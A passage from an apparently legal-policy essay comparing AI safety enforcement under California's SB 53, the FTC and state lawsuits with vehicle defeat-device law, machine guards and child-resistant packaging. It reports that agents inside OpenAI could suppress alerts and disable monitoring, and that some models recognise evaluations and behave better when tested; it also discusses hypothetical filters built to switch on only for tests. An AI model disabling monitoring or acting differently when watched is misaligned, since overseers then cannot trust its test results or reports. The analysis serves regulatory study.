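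The duty to follow a published framework looks like a stronger basis for a claim, but the monitoring promise that Headwaters Wire identifies is in the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. To collect up to $1 million for a framework violation, Bonta would need to find a promise in that document that OpenAI broke. He could instead allege a false statement about catastrophic risk, but he would have to show that the statement fits SB 53's narrow definition of that risk and overcome the good-faith exception.

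Under the Unfair Competition Law, it doesn't matter which document contains the promise. Keeping its more ambitious commitments out of the legally binding framework therefore gives OpenAI little protection from this lawsuit, though it may have reduced the maximum penalty for each broken promise from $1 million to $2,500.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, through the ban on "unlawful" business practices. If OpenAI violated SB 53, that would also be an unlawful business practice, and Bonta could use it to support an injunction, which SB 53's own penalty clause does not offer. The complaint's introduction relies on much the same facts as an SB 53 case would, but it cites the internal policies as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading and does not claim that breaking the policies was itself illegal.

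Bonta may also lack the evidence for an SB 53 claim. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing. If the lawsuit produces OpenAI's test records, they might show whether OpenAI is complying and help resolve the question about the missing risk tiers. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said in October that his office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, so a later claim under SB 53 remains possible.

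### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A provider that says its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests without having measured this has probably broken the law, even if the figure turns out to be right.

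In 2025 the FTC brought a case of this kind against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had developed the underlying model on academic writing only, and independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate, barely better than chance. Such a violation is easy to prove because it requires only the advertisement, the test and some evidence that customers cared about accuracy.

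IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, claimed that its software had no gender or racial bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people. It also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick the system with a photograph, a very ordinary means of defeating face recognition, or with a video. The FTC did not need to show that anyone had fooled the system with a photograph, because promising this protection without adequate evidence was enough.

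Neither company paid a civil penalty. Both agreed to orders that prohibit such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC can usually obtain a penalty for deception only if the company has broken an earlier order or a specific FTC rule, or knew that the agency had already found the same conduct unlawful in another case. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. Because Workado is now under an order, it could face large penalties if it makes another false accuracy claim.

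A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that "deceptive" is a broad word, so a company should have to pay only after an order has specified exactly what it must stop doing. The arrangement works less well when the first violation is the dangerous one. If a provider falsely claims that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, an order against repeating the claim may come too late. California's law instead imposes a small penalty for each violation, starting with the first.

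The FTC is now investigating the largest AI providers. Reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers surfaced a day before Bonta announced his subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October). CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

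If the FTC finds deception by either company, it will probably impose an order, unless it can use one of the routes to a penalty. Such an order would seriously constrain companies that describe their safeguards with every new model, because every later description could bring penalties. Duball also noted that AI companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework proposed by President Trump. If they publicly promise to follow it, the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception, even though the framework is voluntary.

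### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face hack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT's effects on ordinary users. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected children's data without parental oversight.

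SB 53, which deals only with catastrophic risk, would not cover most of this. Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and reported that the state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. That is four times California's figure, but Florida's knowledge requirement is higher. According to OpenClassActions' consumer guide to the case, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the penalty is for wilful violations, meaning that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

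Some of the statements Florida cites will be hard to prove false. Altman's description of ChatGPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like ordinary sales talk. A specific assurance to parents about what the parental controls do is much easier to test. Florida also complains that some advertisements showed ChatGPT diagnosing crop problems or helping to run a business but didn't warn that it makes mistakes. OpenAI will presumably point to the warnings it gives elsewhere.

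Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The National Law Review (2026) highlighted this as going further than the usual product case. Personal liability might worry an executive more than a penalty the company can easily pay, but Florida will need evidence of what Altman himself did.

The parties soon disputed which court should hear the case. Florida's complaint states that it makes no federal claim, which would normally help keep a case in state court. But by August the case was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and OpenAI was trying to keep it away from a state jury, according to AInauten's news digest *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

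Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over similar harms when California filed its case. Kentucky has also sued over an AI chatbot, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted that the firm representing the state had a leading role in the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Those campaigns also used general laws in many states at once, and the prospect of many separate trials gives a company a strong reason to settle. If OpenAI settles these cases, courts may never decide what the laws require of an AI provider.

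### How much warning companies get

General consumer law can cover incidents that legislators did not foresee, which is an advantage in a field that changes this quickly. California's legislature did not foresee in 2025 that the first major incident would be a hack with few victims and little damage, but Bonta could sue over it four months later without waiting for a new statute. General laws also cover small developers that fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, and they let a judge order changes as well as impose a penalty.

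Lawsuits under general laws leave AI providers uncertain about what they must do. OpenAI could not have looked up how isolated a sandbox must be, or how many people must watch a test, to avoid creating a public nuisance in California. A judge would decide this afterward, when the weak point was obvious, and judges in other states might decide it differently. Axios reported that Anthropic has said the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, although the agency has not published any rule on how to design them.

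This objection is much stronger against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim. A provider that promises constant monitoring has little reason to complain of surprise, because it chose the standard itself and can avoid liability by keeping the promise or withdrawing it. Under the nuisance claim, even a company that had promised nothing would have to guess what precautions a court would expect. California's case would be fairer, and probably safer on appeal, if the court based the penalty on the deception claim and limited any nuisance order to specific measures, such as isolating tests from the internet.

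The deception claim raises a different problem because it gives companies a reason to keep quiet. The state uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had never told the public how it monitored its experiments, Bonta would have had a much weaker deception claim, even if the agents had done the same thing. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Consumer law does little to correct this, because it punishes misleading statements but rarely requires a company to say anything about its tests. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments.

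## Volkswagen, Cummins and the emissions defeat device

Unlike the AI penalty clauses, US vehicle-emissions law has a specific rule against defeating a safeguard. Volkswagen (VW) and the engine maker Cummins have together paid more than $3 billion in civil penalties in cases involving this rule. Before selling any vehicles, manufacturers must also tell the regulator about any software that alters their emission controls. Much of the case against Cummins relied on this duty.

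### The definition and its exceptions

The definition starts from a broader and mostly innocent category. An "auxiliary emission control device" is any part of a vehicle's design, including software and settings, that senses something such as temperature or speed in order to turn the emission controls on, off, up or down. According to eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, an online edition of the federal rules, such a feature becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective under "conditions which may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation". There are four exceptions:

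- The official test cycles already substantially include those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the feature to protect it against damage or accident.
- The feature does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The feature applies only to emergency vehicles, to stop an ambulance or fire truck from losing power on a call.

The first exception exists because a manufacturer gains nothing by weakening the controls in conditions that the test covers. The extra pollution would show up in its test results.

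The definition does not mention intent, and a feature can be a defeat device without detecting a test. Software that weakens the emissions controls on every cold morning qualifies unless an exception applies, even if its designers never considered the test.

The manufacturer also carries much of the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can select a design for investigation and test it under any conditions that might occur in normal driving. Under the heavy-duty rules in the eCFR, the manufacturer must then satisfy the agency that the design contains no defeat device. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) placed a similar burden on makers of lighter vehicles while VW was selling its diesels.

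### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In 2006 VW's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and damage the lungs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

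Detecting the emissions test was fairly easy because the test is predictable. A technician drives the car on a dynamometer, a set of indoor rollers, through a published sequence of speeds. VW's software checked for that sequence. When it found a match, the car ran in "dyno mode", with its emission controls working well enough to pass. Otherwise the car ran in "street mode" and emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

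Around 2012 parts of some cars began to fail. The engineers suspected that dyno mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system, so in 2014 they changed the software to start each car in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when it recognised a test. To detect tests more reliably, they also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. VW installed the new version in cars already on the road and falsely told regulators and customers that it was meant to improve durability and emissions.

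### How researchers caught it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. The contract was for only about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers attached portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

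*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that on these routes one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens. California's regulator had tested the same two cars on rollers, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half the limit or less.

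High emissions on the road did not prove that VW had cheated. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, while one Volkswagen stayed within the limit when cruising on flat highways. Thompson and colleagues could innocently explain part of the excess, because one Volkswagen emitted up to 90% more NOx while cleaning its soot filter. But that could not account for a factor of 15. Neither could a cold engine or a fault, because the engines were warm and the researchers had checked for fault codes. They confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not identify the software.

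The study did give regulators something specific to ask about. For more than 18 months, VW employees answered increasingly detailed questions with data and presentations that suggested innocent mechanical problems. EPA first formally accused the company in September 2015, over its cars with 2.0-litre engines. VW later admitted that its 3.0-litre diesels had also contained a defeat device since 2009, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to nine times the standard.

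### What each company paid

The civil penalty was about 7% of the roughly $20 billion that news reports often give as the total for all the VW settlements. The table separates the main sums, using EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* and *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement*.

| | Volkswagen | Cummins |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $1.45 billion | $1.675 billion |
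| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion | None |
| Buybacks, repairs and compensation | Up to $10.033 billion for the 2.0-litre cars | Part of an estimated $326 million |
| Offsetting the pollution | $2.925 billion | The rest of the $326 million |
| Investment in zero-emission vehicles | $2 billion | None |

VW's $1.45 billion payment also settled a claim by the customs agency over the company's false declarations at the border that each car met US environmental law. VW paid another $50 million under a banking law over loans and leases for the cars.

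VW's criminal fine punished deliberate conduct. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. Cummins settled without admitting anything. It said an internal investigation had found no bad faith, according to FreightWaves' *Cummins will pay $1.675B fine for engine emissions violations*.

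Cummins made the diesel engines for nearly a million Ram pickup trucks sold from 2013 to 2023. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about 630,000 of the trucks had defeat devices, which helped them pass the official tests but increased their NOx emissions in some normal driving. Another 330,000 had undisclosed control software that caused no excess emissions. Only the trucks with defeat devices needed a recall, and the repair was a software update.

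| Vehicles counted | Number | Civil penalty per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| VW cars with defeat devices | 590,000 | About $2,460 |
| Cummins trucks with defeat devices | 630,000 | About $2,660 |
| All Cummins trucks with undisclosed software | 960,000 | About $1,740 |

Counting only vehicles with defeat devices, Cummins paid a slightly larger civil penalty per vehicle than VW did, although VW admitted a deliberate fraud and Cummins admitted nothing. This difference means little, since VW also paid a criminal fine of about $4,750 per car and had to offer to buy most of the cars back. But the Cummins case shows that a company can owe a very large civil penalty without any finding that it meant to cheat.

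Both companies paid far less than the maximum. For most of this period, the maximum penalty was $37,500 for each uncertified vehicle sold, or about $22 billion for VW's 590,000 cars. VW paid between 6% and 7% of that, close to the share that Spectrum paid over its coffeemakers. Cummins paid less than 5% of its maximum, which was at least $36 billion.

### The false application

A manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from EPA before it can sell a new vehicle. In its application, the manufacturer must list every auxiliary emission control device, state what each one senses and justify its use. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must explain in detail why it is not a defeat device. An authorised representative signs the application, which includes a statement that the vehicles comply.

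The certificate covers only vehicles that match the application "in all material respects". If the manufacturer leaves a device off the application, the vehicles don't match it, so they have no valid certificate and every sale is illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Cummins Inc* (2024) makes four separate claims and applies this argument to all of the nearly one million trucks, including the 330,000 that polluted no more than they should.

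| Claim | What the government must show | Maximum for violations after 2 November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling uncertified vehicles | The trucks differ materially from the application | $57,617 per vehicle |
| Making or installing a part that defeats a control | Defeating the control is a principal effect of the part, and Cummins knew or should have known of this use | $5,761 per part |
| Disabling a control before sale | The software makes a required control inoperative | $57,617 per vehicle |
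| Failing to report | Cummins left required information out | $57,617 per day |

To prove that software is a defeat device, the government has to measure its effect on emissions, show that the conditions in which it has that effect occur in normal driving, and answer any argument that it protects the engine. Experts can dispute each step. To prove nondisclosure, the government has to find the software in the vehicle and check whether it is on the list, though the parties can still dispute whether the omission was material. The first and last claims also don't require the government to prove what Cummins knew.

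The omission also weakens the company's other defences. A manufacturer that really needs to protect its engine has every reason to say so in its application, where EPA can accept or reject the argument. The argument is much harder to believe if the manufacturer first raises it after being caught.

The law can punish harmless paperwork errors as severely as serious pollution, which is an obvious objection to it, but enforcers seem to impose far smaller penalties for concealment alone. Cummins could have faced about $19 billion in penalties for the 330,000 trucks that caused no excess emissions. In a separate case, Cummins had changed about 120,000 engines after California certified them, without telling the regulator, and had installed undisclosed devices that increased emissions in another 2,000. The California Air Resources Board's *Cummins Inc. Settlement* puts the penalties at about $32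 million, or roughly $260 per engine. That is about a tenth of the penalty per defeat device in the larger case, although Cummins's full cooperation may explain some of the difference.

Regulators still had to suspect the software before they could compare it with the list. After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA warned manufacturers that it would start testing vehicles in unannounced conditions, and EPA's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to* (2024) credits that programme with finding the Cummins devices. In 2018 the agency noticed the problem in 2019 model-year trucks, which led it to ask about earlier ones. Some of those earlier trucks had been on the road for about five years by then.

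### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The US definition of a defeat device has survived the change of administration. The rules for cars and light trucks still contained it in July 2026, and eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* showed an almost identical version for heavy-duty engines in August. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded guilty in March 2025 to charges over false engine data, in a case that began under the previous administration.

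In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, while keeping civil enforcement available. The change mostly helps mechanics and sellers of aftermarket kits. It is still illegal for a manufacturer to install a defeat device or fail to disclose one in an application, but with less criminal enforcement, deterrence depends more on civil penalties.

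### "Normal use" in the European Union

EU law defines a defeat device in nearly the same words, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to decide what "normal" means.

The first major ruling, in December 2020, came from a French case about a manufacturer whose software recognised the official approval test. During the test, the software increased exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce NOx. According to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), the court found that the software was a defeat device even if the emission controls occasionally worked just as well in normal driving, and that the manufacturer could not justify it by arguing that it prevented the engine from ageing or clogging up.

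The Court's second finding limited the exception to sudden risks of damage that make the car dangerous to drive. Emission controls often cause wear, as VW's engineers found when their cars spent too long in dyno mode. If ordinary wear were enough to justify weakening a control, almost any manufacturer could claim the exception.

The software in the 2022 cases responded to outside temperature and did not detect tests. VW had issued it as an update to replace its test-detecting software. The updated cars used full exhaust gas recirculation only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C, a range known as a temperature window. They polluted more below 15°C, which is ordinary weather in Austria and Germany for much of the year.

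The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 124/22* (2022) reports the ruling that software is a prohibited defeat device if it weakens emissions controls at normal temperatures during most of the year. Normal use therefore means real driving conditions, including cold weather and mountain roads, and a manufacturer cannot redefine it as test conditions. The Court added that the engine-protection exception could not cover a device that operated for most of the year, even if the engine did need protecting, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

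Under the rulings, the defect is serious enough that a buyer may in principle be able to cancel the purchase. In another case that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that approved environmental groups must be able to challenge a vehicle's approval in court (*Press Release No 176/22*, 2022).

### A defeat device in an AI model

The vehicle rule needs little rewording for AI. A defeat device would be any feature that senses something about a request, a user or the model's surroundings and weakens a safeguard in conditions the provider can reasonably expect in normal use. The rigged pathogen filter from the earlier examples is an easy case, and the invented examples below include harder ones.

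| Configuration | Does it detect a test? | Likely result under the vehicle rule |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen filter runs only on requests that resemble a published safety test | Yes | Defeat device |
| The filter switches off whenever traffic is heavy | No | Defeat device, unless this is rare and prevents a dangerous failure |
| The filter reads only the first 20 messages of a conversation, and the safety tests used short conversations | No | Defeat device |
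| The filter has the same limit, but the safety tests included long conversations | No | Probably allowed, because the results include the weakness |
| The provider removes the filter for evaluators who want to measure what the model can do without it | No | Not a defeat device, because the product is safer than the version tested |

The filter that switches off in heavy traffic resembles the temperature window. If traffic is heavy every weekday afternoon, the filter is off during normal use, even if the provider has a genuine engineering reason, such as keeping the service running, and never meant to fool anyone. On the Court of Justice's reasoning, the provider should buy more computing power or admit that the filter works only part of the time.

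VW's cars controlled emissions more strictly in testing than on the road, whereas OpenAI ran its test before the Hugging Face hack without the filters it uses in public service. A rule requiring models to be identical in testing and in service would ban some of the most useful safety tests.

The disclosure list is probably the part of emissions law most worth copying. A law could require AI providers to tell a regulator about every feature that weakens a safeguard in some conditions, and to give a reason for each. If an engineer then limited the pathogen filter to requests that look like tests, the regulator could prove a violation by comparing the system with the list, without proving that the filter would have stopped a dangerous request. The list would have to cover later changes too, because providers update models and filters far more often than Cummins changed its engines. Neither SB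 53 nor the AI Act makes a provider's right to sell depend on an exact description of its safeguards.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators measure NOx in grams per kilometre both on the road and in the laboratory, and the legal limit uses the same unit. AI safety has no equivalent measure. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test and 90% in service, the safeguard may have become weaker, or real users may have asked harder questions. An enforcer would have to give the model comparable requests in both settings before it could blame the provider.

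"Normal use" is also harder to define for a model. Normal driving includes hills and cold weather, but drivers rarely try to make their cars pollute, whereas some users of any popular chatbot will try to get around its filters. The vehicle definition covers what a product does in ordinary conditions. It is much less useful for dealing with foreseeable bypass by users, which the law on machine guards and child-resistant packaging addresses more directly.

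Outsiders would also struggle to run a similar test to the West Virginia study on an AI model. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it with measuring equipment on board. A researcher can open an ordinary account with an AI company, but the provider can see every request and may block an account that keeps asking about pathogens. Outsiders cannot test models that the company uses only internally. The European Commission's power to make a provider disable its logging during an evaluation would help keep requests hidden from the provider, but only when the Commission runs the evaluation.

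The comparison is weakest when nobody designed the model to behave differently in tests. VW's engineers wrote the code that detected a test, and a manager approved it. A language model may learn in training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. AI developers and outside researchers reported in 2025 that some models could recognise when they were being evaluated and misbehaved less when they did. Such a model can pass a test for much the same reason as a VW diesel, but there is no line of code for an investigator to find, and nobody approved the behaviour.

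The US rule's definition of a design element includes "the results of systems interaction", which could arguably cover behaviour that emerges from training. However, the element must also sense something "for the purpose of" changing the controls, which suggests that somebody had a purpose. A court applying those words to a model would have to decide whether a purpose can exist in the training process or the model itself, or only in the minds of staff. The last reading seems the most natural for a law that punishes companies.

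A legislature could avoid the problem by ignoring purpose and penalising any provider whose model is less safe in service than in testing. This would be simple to enforce but would punish providers for something they don't yet know how to prevent reliably. Cummins could remove its defeat devices with a software update, whereas retraining a model to stop distinguishing tests from real use may only make that ability harder to detect. A rule that penalised only a deliberate switch would have a worse flaw, because a provider could protect itself by never checking whether its model behaves differently when tested.

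The "knew or should have known" standard from the Cummins complaint is a better compromise. Like the due-care standard for consumer products, it would not excuse a provider that skipped an obvious check, such as comparing the model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its real conversations. It would also cover a provider that kept training its model on questions like those in the safety test, watched the scores rise and ignored evidence that the model still gave dangerous answers to real users. Its staff would not have written a test detector, but they would have had good reason to suspect that the training was producing one.

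Even without a rule on defeat devices, a provider that finds such a difference could be charged with making a misleading statement under SB 53 or consumer law. This could happen if it published a high refusal rate as evidence of safety but left out its finding that the model refuses mainly when it seems to recognise a test. The enforcer would not have to decide whether anyone designed the behaviour. Publishing the finding with the figure would largely remove the basis for the charge, but it would not make the model any safer.

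## Machine guards and child-resistant packaging: safeguards beaten with everyday objects

The users who defeat machine guards and child-resistant caps are often the people these safeguards are meant to protect. Regulators and engineers in both fields have had to decide how hard a safeguard must be to defeat.

### What counts as defeating a machine guard

Many industrial machines have a guard, such as a hinged door, that keeps workers away from moving parts. An interlock stops the machine from running while the guard is open. One common kind has a switch on the frame and a metal tongue, called an actuator, on the door. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which lets the machine start. A worker can run the machine with the door open by pushing something else into the switch.

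ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), an international standard usually known by its number, ISO 14119, calls this "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The definition covers any reasonably foreseeable action, "either manually or by using readily available objects", that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. The result must be that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend, or without the necessary protection. The notes to the definition list what is readily available:

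- screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys and pliers, and any tool that the machine's intended use requires
- screws, needles and pieces of sheet metal
- everyday objects such as keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire
- spare actuators, and spare or master keys that nobody controls

Few people own a spare actuator, but a factory may well have one, so "readily available" seems to mean available to the people around the machine. A fairly specialised tool can qualify if they need it for their normal work. Building an electronic copy of a coded radio tag would probably fall outside the definition.

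### Removing the motive, then making bypass harder

The designer has to consider why anyone would bypass the interlock as well as how. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* explains that, under the 2013 edition of the standard, the designer begins with basic measures for choosing and installing the device. If workers would still have a motive to defeat it, the designer tries to remove the motive, and adds further obstacles if that fails. Fortress has an interest in the subject because it sells interlocks, but the current edition also has separate clauses on motive and on making defeat harder.

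Workers often defeat machine guards for practical reasons. If a machine stops whenever its door opens, a worker cannot watch the cutting tool while adjusting it. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to the first edition that alternative modes of operation can remove the temptation to defeat the guard. For example, a set-up mode could let the machine run slowly with the door open for as long as the worker holds down a button.

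A designer can make bypass harder by putting the switch out of reach or using a coded actuator, which works only with a matching switch. The safety magazine SHP Online also mentions cyclic testing, in which the control system checks at intervals that the interlock still responds. ISO 14119 grades coded actuators by the number of possible codes. Low-level actuators have at most nine, so a spare picked at random has at least a one-in-nine chance of working, while high-level actuators have more than 1,000.

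The 2007 amendment tied the extent of these measures to the likelihood of an attempt and the danger if it succeeded. It also required that interlocks "cannot be defeated in a reasonably foreseeable manner", if necessary through instructions for installation and maintenance. The stated aim of the 2024 edition is only to minimise the possibility of defeat, which is more realistic but harder to enforce. An inspector can defeat an interlock with a coin and a roll of tape, but the manufacturer can always argue that it had minimised the possibility.

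ISO standards are voluntary. In the European Union, the legal duty comes from the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation of 2023 will replace on 20 January 2027. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new regulation requires manufacturers to design machinery that is safe even under foreseeable misuse. Guards must not be easy to bypass. Where the risks justify it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, so the duty covers outside attackers as well as workers. A manufacturer that can foresee a bypass probably cannot escape the duty by forbidding the bypass in the manual.

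### How often workers bypass guards

German accident insurers had long suspected that workers often disabled guards on purpose. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how often this happened or a clear idea why (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*). The insurers' research project tried to find out with two surveys involving more than 1,000 workplace-safety experts (Lüken, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*).

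Experts' answers suggested that workers had bypassed the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. DGUV, the German accident insurers' federation, lists simpler or faster work among the reasons. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports the figure as a share of protective devices instead of machines. One machine can have several guards, so the two claims differ, and the insurers' own wording is safer to follow.

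Much of the blame fell on design, because many machines had no safe way for workers to set them up, adjust them or find a fault. KANBrief noted that workers bypassed devices on newer machines as well as obsolete ones. Some of this is hard to call misuse, since workers sometimes had to bypass a device before they could do maintenance, according to DGUV's project summary.

The 37% figure is an estimate from people who visit factories, and nobody checked it by inspecting a random sample of machines. A later survey of about 840 specialists, run from the end of 2019 to the summer of 2022, put the share at more than a quarter. It also attributed about 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal, to tampering and found that management mostly tolerated it, according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022). DGUV recruited the respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people already worried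 about tampering were probably more likely to answer. The two surveys therefore don't show that tampering has declined.

Even if the true share were half what each survey found, workers would still be bypassing the guards on more than one machine in ten, and a manufacturer could hardly claim that the bypassing was legally unforeseeable.

### Fifty children and ten minutes

US law requires child-resistant packaging for many medicines and household chemicals, and the rules define "child-resistant" by a test. The eCFR sets out the procedure, including the words the tester must use.

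The first panel has 50 children: 15 aged 42 to 44 months, 20 aged 45 to 48 months and 15 aged 49 to 51 months. They work in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children have five minutes. They may bang the package, pry at it, talk about it and watch each other, but they may not open each other's packages. The tester must not offer a reward or suggest that the test is a game or a race.

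If either child has not opened their package, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. A child who has watched a parent take a pill has seen much the same thing. The children then get another five minutes. If they have not yet tried using their teeth, the tester tells them they can.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. For unit packaging, such as blister packs, only the 80% requirement applies, and a child counts as having opened the package only after getting at more than eight units, or at enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child if that is fewer.

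A panel of 50 children can give a misleading result by chance, so the rules allow up to three more panels. The package passes only if both running totals are low enough, and it fails if either is too high. If the result falls in between, another panel tests the package.

| Children tested so far | Opened in first 5 minutes: pass | Opened in first 5 minutes: fail | Opened in full 10 minutes: pass | Opened in full 10 minutes: fail |
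|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 3 | 11 or more | Up to 5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | Up to 10 | 19 or more | Up to 15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | Up to 18 | 26 or more | Up to 25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | Up to 30 | 31 or more | Up to 40 | 41 or more |

Suppose that 4 of the first 50 children open a new bottle before the demonstration and 5 more open it afterwards. The totals, 4 before the demonstration and 9 overall, are both inconclusive, so a second group of 50 tries. In that group, 3 children open the bottle before the demonstration and 3 more open it afterwards. The totals are now 7 and 15 out of 100, and the bottle passes. If one more child had opened it after the demonstration, the overall total would have been 16 and a third group would have had to try.

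The limits for the first panel allow for chance in both directions. The passing limit for the ten-minute count is five openings out of 50, or 10%, which is half the permitted rate. But a bottle that 14 children open (28%) can stay in the test if its five-minute total is low enough. If exactly 20% of all children could open a bottle, it would have about a 5% chance of passing the ten-minute count on the first panel and a 6% chance of failing it. By the fourth panel, the limits out of 200 children are 30 openings (15%) at five minutes and 40 (20%) at ten minutes.

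### The test for older adults

A bottle that nobody could open would pass the child test, so most packages must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or older. Each adult has five minutes to open and close the package using only the printed instructions, then one minute to repeat this with an identical one. At least 90 must succeed both times. Anyone who cannot open the package in the first five minutes tries two ordinary containers, and the tester replaces those who cannot open and close these either.

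The original panel consisted of adults aged 18 to 45. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced it with the older group. Younger adults now test only products that must come in aerosol or metal containers.

The adult test, like the clause on motive for machines, gives people less reason to defeat the safeguard. A grandparent who struggles with a cap may leave it off or move the pills to an ordinary jar, either of which removes the child's protection. The packaging must also stay child-resistant in contact with its contents and through the usual number of openings.

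### Penalties and recalls

Selling a product without the required child-resistant packaging is illegal even if no child opens it. The Department of Justice announced that a federal court imposed a $5 million civil penalty and an injunction on the drug maker Dr. Reddy's in January 2018. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018), the government alleged that the company had distributed five prescription drugs between 2008 and 2012 in blister packs it had not tested.

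The government also alleged that Dr. Reddy's had failed to issue certificates that its packaging complied and had "knowingly" failed to report the problem (consent decree, Department of Justice, 2018). Under the due-care standard for consumer products, a company that never ran the test cannot easily claim ignorance. Even so, the case did not end until nearly six years after the CPSC began investigating.

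On 29 October 2026, the CPSC announced a recall of about 11,000 bottles of minoxidil hair-regrowth treatment (*RootStim Recalls Minoxidil Hair Regrowth Treatment Bottles*). Minoxidil can poison young children, and the bottles were not child-resistant. Nobody had reported an injury. The seller offered replacements, and the recall itself carried no penalty.

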